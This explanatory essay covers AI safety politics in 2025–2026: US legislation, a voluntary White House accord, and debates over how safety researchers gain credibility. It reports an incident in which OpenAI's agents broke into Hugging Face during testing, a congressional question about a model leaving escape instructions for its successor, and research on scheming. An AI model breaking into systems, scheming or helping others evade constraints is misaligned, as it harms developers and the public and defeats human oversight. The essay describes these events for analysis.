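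The administration itself made that distinction. The AI plan it published the same day called for research into how models work and how to control them, and for tests of whether they could help someone make weapons. Officials who would not defend "AI safety" by name were funding some of that work under other headings.

That October, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described his fear of what the industry was building. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

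Anthropic had supported SB 53 and opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, so an official was right to ask what it stood to gain. But Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. The law is unlikely to destroy start-ups because most don't have to follow it, though it could still burden a company that grows past the threshold.

Lawmakers were less hostile to regulation than the White House was. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many senators were concerned about children, artists or the rights of their states, so the vote was not an endorsement of the safety movement's arguments.

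### Congress after the attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 governments had much better evidence of danger. Before the summer, the US administration's policy was voluntary cooperation. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June that asked agencies to arrange government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before developers shared them with other trusted partners. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

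Congress reacted within two days to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

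In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). One question to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). A few years earlier, a politician might have been embarrassed to ask that. But Democrats were in the minority, and only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange for the executives to testify under oath.

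Some Republicans responded to the attack. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reports that the Senate opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Josh Hawley, the Republican senator behind that investigation, and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. But Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, find no agreement on what to do, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the industry's warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington.

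Trump was the main obstacle. Axios reported in mid-September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He had access to the same facts as Hawley, so evidence alone can't explain their different reactions.

Trump was more willing to treat the danger as a matter between great powers. In a letter on 24 September, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, urged him to seek cooperation with China on safety testing and incident reporting. The next day, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The letter probably came too late to affect the result, but it shows that members of both parties wanted something similar. The two governments didn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called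 the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Safety campaigners had asked for all of these, but wanted them to be compulsory.

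The ceremony presented the measures as a vote of confidence in the industry. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also issued an order renaming AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke at the White House about building public confidence that the technology works as intended. Trump had rejected guardrails, but he accepted several once they were voluntary and had an optimistic name.

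The AI accord was vague at first, but US officials met the companies that signed it on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
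| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent committee of the board review whether they are complying |

The second promise addresses almost exactly what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the summer's evidence did affect the policy. But the companies must hire an auditor a month before their standards are due. They also write the standards and choose the auditor, who may have little power to object if the standards are weak. The accord gives critics of empty gestures something specific to check in February, which they didn't have in September.

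### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills, so the result isn't a clear mandate for preventing catastrophes.

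Two weeks later, members of both parties launched the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. Their announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), gives the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the reason. This is direct evidence of what persuaded the members, or at least of what they thought would persuade others. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) notes that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulation. With the three chairs, the caucus has 29 members, about 7% of the House.

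Members of the US Congress don't agree on what AI safety requires. Greg Casar wants to outlaw superintelligence, while Jay Obernolte wants federal rules to replace many state ones. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes Casar's bill, the strictest of the main proposals.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown |
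| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, usually within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Oversee advanced AI federally and stop states from adding certain new duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Casar (Democrat) and Bernie Sanders (independent) | Pause advanced development until a new department has safety rules, and ban superintelligence |

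None of these bills had become law by early December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and might go ahead without Obernolte. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte hoped that a bill from the summer would pass before the new Congress met on 3 January. The bill would give CAISI, the renamed safety institute, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The report's headline describes the effort as an attempt to lock in weak regulation, but the money would also make the institute harder to close.

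The companies' leaders renewed their requests on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, hours after Amodei asked for government powers to halt development. It attributes the improved chances of a safety law to the elections and to public concern. The same requests had failed in Washington in September. Company leaders had not become much more persuasive in the ten weeks since, but the election had changed who would be in office in January.

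### What lawmakers and their advisers say

Laws and speeches show what politicians are willing to do in public, but there is little direct evidence of what they believe. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Most supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republicans rose from a minority to a majority between surveys. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. But local officials don't write national laws, and both surveys came before the partisan quarrels of 2025.

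Campaigners have talked to more senior politicians, but they have a reason to report success. ControlAI, a British group that wants to prevent superintelligence, said in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers, few of whom knew much about AI or its risks. By December, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This shows that a politician can now publicly support such a call without expecting ridicule, but not that most would. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are more likely to be sympathetic, and Westminster alone has more than 1,400 MPs and peers. Backbenchers also risk little by signing a statement.

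American campaigners became optimistic after the midterms. HeadTopics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying "vibes have definitely shifted". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to a Republican senator who was calling a Trump official to testify about dealings with a technology company. But that hearing concerned Nvidia's chip sales to China and followed a spy scandal involving the company's chief executive, so it is better evidence of worry about China than about rogue AI.

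Toner, who became interim head of CSET in 2025, has a different view of how officials decide whom to believe. She told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington stop listening to anyone who always reaches the same conclusion, whatever the evidence. This is most obvious with paid lobbyists, but she thinks it also happens to unpaid safety advocates if every paper they write concludes that the risks are high and the government must take drastic action. If she is right, officials could stop listening to an advocate whose conclusions were all correct.

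She also says that policymakers are busy and that many have never heard the arguments, because people who work on AI mostly discuss them with one another. She rejects the common belief that policymakers are too stupid to understand technology, and recommends explanations that assume no background knowledge. ControlAI's account of its meetings gives her view some support, because ControlAI is the kind of group whose conclusions everyone knows in advance.

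Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, was less hopeful. He thought facts mattered less than they used to, and that so much money now depended on AI policy that honest researchers might need some "dark arts" to compete. Toner replied that researchers could do much more than post a report online without playing dirty, such as briefing officials and helping their staff draft laws. She said the specialists inside government still wanted evidence, because policies based on mistakes tend to backfire. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment abroad, for instance, CSET asked whether officials had the information they would need to enforce them.

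Toner has an interest in this answer because CSET's reputation depends on being seen as neutral, and much of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded much AI safety work. She says CSET prevents its funders from influencing its findings. Her account is also more convincing about specialists than about elected leaders. Sacks and Trump had plenty of briefings, and better evidence did not make them support binding rules.

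She noticed that by late 2025, before any of the incidents of 2026, members of Congress were asking more questions about superintelligence and loss of control. She suggested that politicians had become better informed, and that company leaders had made the subject respectable by discussing it openly. If so, the warnings that many outsiders dismissed as marketing had made it easier for lawmakers to ask about the danger, months before an AI agent attacked Hugging Face.

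## Whether credibility should shape safety priorities

If politicians and engineers judge safety work partly by how serious it looks, safety researchers have a reason to consider their audience when they choose what to study and what to say. They disagree about how much this should influence them. Some think even sound research does little good if outsiders dismiss it. Others fear that researchers who try to impress outsiders will neglect the most important work.

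### Value and the chance of adoption

Suppose a safety team can take on one of two projects. The first would prevent 10 units of harm if AI developers adopted it, but it is strange and hard to explain, so the team gives it a 20% chance of adoption. The second would prevent 4 units, but engineers already like the idea, so the team gives it a 60% chance.

| Choice | Worth if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected worth |
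|---|---|---|---|
| Strange project | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Familiar project | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Strange project, better explained | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

The familiar project is better than the strange one as things stand. But if a clearer explanation would raise the strange project's chance to 30%, or even to just over 24%, explaining it is better than switching. A team should therefore find out why people reject an idea before giving it up, because those people may only have misunderstood it.

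Explaining a project is different from diluting it. If the team reached 30% by removing whatever developers disliked, and what remained prevented only 6 units of harm, the project would be worth 1.8 units, less than before.

The numbers in the example are guesses, and small errors can change the result. If the familiar project would prevent 3 units instead of 4, it would be worth 1.8, less than the strange one. The example also leaves out a lot. Explaining a project takes time that the team could spend on research, and other teams may do a popular project anyway. Some research needs hardly any adopters, for example when it shows one developer that a safeguard it relies on doesn't work. A weak safeguard can also do harm if it persuades people that they don't need a stronger one.

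The example also assumes the projects are unrelated, but a success can make people more willing to listen next time. Suppose the team has time for both projects, and success with the familiar one would raise the strange one's chance of success from 20% to 35%. If the team does the familiar project first, the strange one's chance averages 29%, and the two together are worth 5.3. In the other order they are worth 4.4, assuming success with the strange project wouldn't help the familiar one. This is a good argument for building a reputation first, unless the danger arrives before the team gets to the second project.

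### Reasons to care what outsiders think

A safety method prevents harm only if people use it, and those people are often engineers or managers who aren't especially worried about AI. Field found that the experts he surveyed fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. A method that makes sense only to the second group will be hard to get adopted in a company where the first group makes the decisions. Users who keep running into foolish refusals may also switch to a product with fewer safeguards.

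Credibility also brings in talent. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The subject has since become popular with students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Better models and more jobs could explain much of that growth, so it doesn't measure the effect of credibility alone.

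Concrete demonstrations can persuade people who ignore speculation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) quotes Krueger as saying that people outside the field fill the gaps in their knowledge with "wildly optimistic assumptions". Krueger wanted researchers to show policymakers specific dangers, including by demonstrating models behaving badly. Events in 2026 support him. Members of Congress gave the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as their reason for founding an AI safety caucus, although the theoretical arguments had been available for more than a decade.

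But demonstrations can mislead the people who make them. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that a close-knit group of worried researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour, as the ape researchers did with their animals. If critics later discredit a famous demonstration, they may trust the next one less.

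### How the pursuit of credibility can distort research

The clearest account of how concern for appearances shapes research comes from inside OpenAI. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers who expected to be refused permission to publish wondered why they should start a project. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher saying that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

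These accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but the incentive they describe would exist at any company that sells AI. A communications department worries about findings that would embarrass the company, and those may be the findings outsiders most need. The same incentive favours work on rude answers, which make the news, over work on weaknesses that only a skilled attacker would notice. Safety work can then become brand protection, even if every researcher on the team is sincere.

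Outsiders can also be slow to recognise good work. If early alignment researchers had waited for computer science departments to approve, they would have started years later. However, this argument makes unpopular ideas look better than they are, because people remember the fringe ideas that became respectable and forget the many that were rightly ignored.

### What 17 insiders thought had gone wrong

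Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked each one what big mistakes the field had made.

| Mistake | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract, theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Supporting the rise of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
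| Neglecting public opinion and policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

The counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone, and an interviewee who didn't mention a mistake may still have considered it one. All 17 interviewees already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, so these criticisms come from allies. McLean also approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early safety organisation that several interviewees criticised, but none were available.

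The most common complaint was about substance as well as image. Alex Turner, for example, objected to a claim in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that an AI trained with rewards will end up seeking the reward itself. Turner said this might happen in some systems but not necessarily in all of them. If he is right, sceptics had good reason to find such arguments unconvincing, and publicizing the arguments better would have spread the error.

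Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work in an interview. He said theory was the best work available when MIRI did much of it, because there were no highly capable general models to experiment on. By the time he spoke, he thought the best research was all empirical. A reader of Transformer argued in 2026 that the complaint about theory was out of date, because Anthropic and Redwood Research had since demonstrated problems that early researchers had only predicted.

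Better wording can't fix the complaint about the AI companies. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people who were very worried about climate change. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, as saying that outsiders struggle to judge how far to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Costly signaling theory supports his point, since an action that a power-seeker would also take is no evidence of good intentions.

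### Jargon and closed circles

Two of McLean's interviewees complained about jargon such as "x-risk", short for existential risk, and "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They thought it put newcomers off and made the field sound like a cult. One of them conceded that shorthand speeds up conversation between specialists. Researchers can easily settle this dispute without changing what they study, by using the terms among themselves and plain words with everyone else.

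Deciding where to publish is harder. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Many safety researchers instead post their work on forums such as LessWrong, where they get detailed replies quickly. But many of the people who reply share their assumptions, and outsiders can't easily tell which posts are good.

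Krueger has asked researchers why they don't publish in the usual places. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they were too busy or didn't know how to write machine learning papers. None of these answers is a reason to think that outside review wouldn't improve the work. Academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, which wastes effort whether or not it harms the field's reputation.

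Readers of Transformer objected that this picture was outdated. One said that most MATS researchers now publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had made a big effort to involve traditional academics. Another doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular. Peer review in computer science also has problems, since some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Review by a knowledgeable critic who doesn't share the researchers' assumptions is probably more valuable than publication in a respected journal, although publication does more to reassure the public.

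Secrecy makes outside criticism harder still. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. They worried that publishing would help developers build more powerful AI or encourage investment in it. That is a serious reason to withhold some findings, but withholding them also prevents others from catching mistakes.

### How blunt to be

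Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks that safety advocates too often hide their real fears. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they believed. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

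If those guests privately feared a takeover by AI, their caution was misleading as well as unnecessary. A lawmaker who accepted the milder warning might restrict what models say about nuclear physics, which would not stop an AI agent from escaping its developer. But this is one anecdote from someone arguing for a position, and some of the guests may have said what they thought.

Soares also disagreed with a friend who helped write SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction and ask for much tougher rules. After the veto, the friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He thinks it looks "fishy" to believe that everyone may die and ask only for annual reports. The bill also required developers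 to be able to shut their models down, which his description omits, but even that was mild compared with what he wanted.

Soares admits that the veto fitted both views. Three months after he wrote, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law. That supports the friend's view if the aim was to pass something, but it doesn't show that SB 53 will prevent the disaster Soares fears. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of its AI safety bills, strict or mild, so the federal record doesn't yet favour either approach.

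As evidence that bluntness works, Soares cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to comment on it before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. That is an impressive response, but most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had been willing to endorse it publicly when Soares wrote. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law.

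ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers also tested whether frank talk about extinction drives politicians away. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that people had advised the group to concentrate on "current issues" instead. By February 2026, 112 lawmakers had supported its campaign, by the group's own count. Frank talk therefore doesn't drive every politician away, though a gentler message might have won as many supporters.

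McLean's interviewees were divided on this too. Four thought some advocates put people off with extreme or weird views, and gave Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster as an example. Krueger thought the field was too afraid of phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and express the worry clearly. Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate what people say from how they say it. Soares wants people to state their beliefs openly, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. By his standard, someone who thinks disaster is possible but unlikely should say both.

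A vivid description can be inaccurate even when the speaker is sincere. Nora Belrose told McLean that researchers should describe AI in human terms more often because doing so catches people's attention. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, considers describing AI this way one of the field's mistakes. He argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that a capable problem-solving system need not resemble an animal, since it did not evolve through a struggle to survive. If Drexler is right, stories about AI systems that want to live may draw attention to the wrong danger.

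### Experts or a popular movement

The dispute over candour is also about whom to address. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, notes that some advocates think the public already cares and needs a voice, while others think appeals to the elite have failed. He opposes building a movement. He told Transformer that popular causes such as stopping data centres could push existential risk aside, and that a badly run campaign could ruin what he considers the field's best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

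Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replied that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that organised voters will shape what it does. He thinks worries about jobs and surveillance can lead people to the larger problem of unaccountable companies. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. That could mean extinction risk needs allies, as McCoy believes, or that allies would soon forget it, as Leicht fears.

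A larger movement is also harder to keep credible. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down. A reader of Transformer warned that a campaign built around left-wing causes would make AI safety a partisan issue and lose support on the right.

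Staying close to the companies also has risks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers inside the laboratories with winning a significant share of computing power for alignment. It also reports a fear that companies could use advocates' work as safetywashing while continuing to build more powerful models. Either strategy can make the field look compromised, so advocates can't choose between them on appearance alone.

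### A broader meaning of "safety"

Some scholars think the field could become more credible by changing what it includes. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and noted that companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safeguards from people who reject predictions of extinction. Kasirzadeh adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press) that practical lawmakers may be wary of anything that sounds like "mere science fiction".

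Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are corrupted or unusual data that can make a system fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering long practised in fields such as aviation.

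The review shows that much ordinary safety work exists, but it is a poor guide to that work's share of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is common in papers about noisy data. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and similar forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, as they acknowledge. The number of papers about a risk is also weak evidence of its size. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offer the three drawbacks as possibilities and don't test them. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments give some reason for doubt, since reading about catastrophe didn't make people care less about present harms.

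A broad definition of safety also causes problems. If every gain in reliability counts as safety, a company can present ordinary product improvements as safety work, the practice Ren and colleagues were trying to expose. The word can also become too vague to be useful. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* observes that in President Biden's executive order on AI, it seemed to cover everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biological security. A shared word helps different groups cooperate, but it also lets an opponent of one meaning attack them all, as American officials did when they associated safety with censorship. Naming the specific harm avoids most of these problems, and lets an engineer who doubts that AI will cause extinction support a test for software flaws.

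### Why a correct warning often looks wrong

Someone can give an accurate warning and still lose credibility. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 10% each year. The chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so someone who gave exactly the right warning would probably not have seen a disaster after five years. The chance of at least one disaster doesn't pass 50% until the seventh year.

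The quiet years should still lower our confidence in the warning, but not by much. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year. The chance of five quiet years is 59% if the risk is 10% and 95% if it is 1%, so the reader's confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 38%. If the warner had instead put the risk at 50% a year, the reader's confidence in that figure should fall from 50% to 3%. People who remember only that someone predicted disaster will treat the two warnings alike.

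In 2023 some people who feared AI worried that their warnings had caught on too early. If dangerous systems were still decades away, the public would remember the alarm as silly just when the risk became acute. Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would dismiss the warnings. The second group has been closer to the truth so far, since polls in 2026 found more concern. But the attack on Hugging Face confirmed only that agents can break into systems on their own. People who predicted extinction by 2030 will still look foolish if it doesn't happen, and they may discredit more careful forecasters too.

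One remedy is to give a probability and a date. "A 10% chance by the end of 2027 that an AI agent shuts down a hospital" is much easier to check than "AI is becoming dangerous". But a single forecast of 10% can't be proved wrong, because it allows for either outcome. Forecasters need a long record to be judged. If someone makes only five independent forecasts of 10%, and every estimate is correct, there is a 59% chance that none of the events happens. Nobody can build a record on human extinction, and skill at predicting cyberattacks may not carry over to it.

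Forecasters can also make their predictions conditional, for instance by saying that they expect a disaster only if companies don't improve their security. This protects their credibility when a warning works. Engineers repaired a great deal of software before 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been hype. But after a quiet year, a forecaster can always excuse a failed prediction by claiming that security improved, so forecasters need to say in advance what improvement would count.

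These remedies help only if the numbers and conditions reach the public, and headlines have little room for either. They also don't determine whether to act. A $1 precaution that would prevent a $100 loss is worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%, so it can be right to act on a warning that will probably look mistaken.

It is hard to word a warning so that people can check it. In September 2026, Amodei warned that agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The dates are clear, but he described only what agents might be able to do, so if the internet is still working normally in September 2027, that won't show whether he was wrong.
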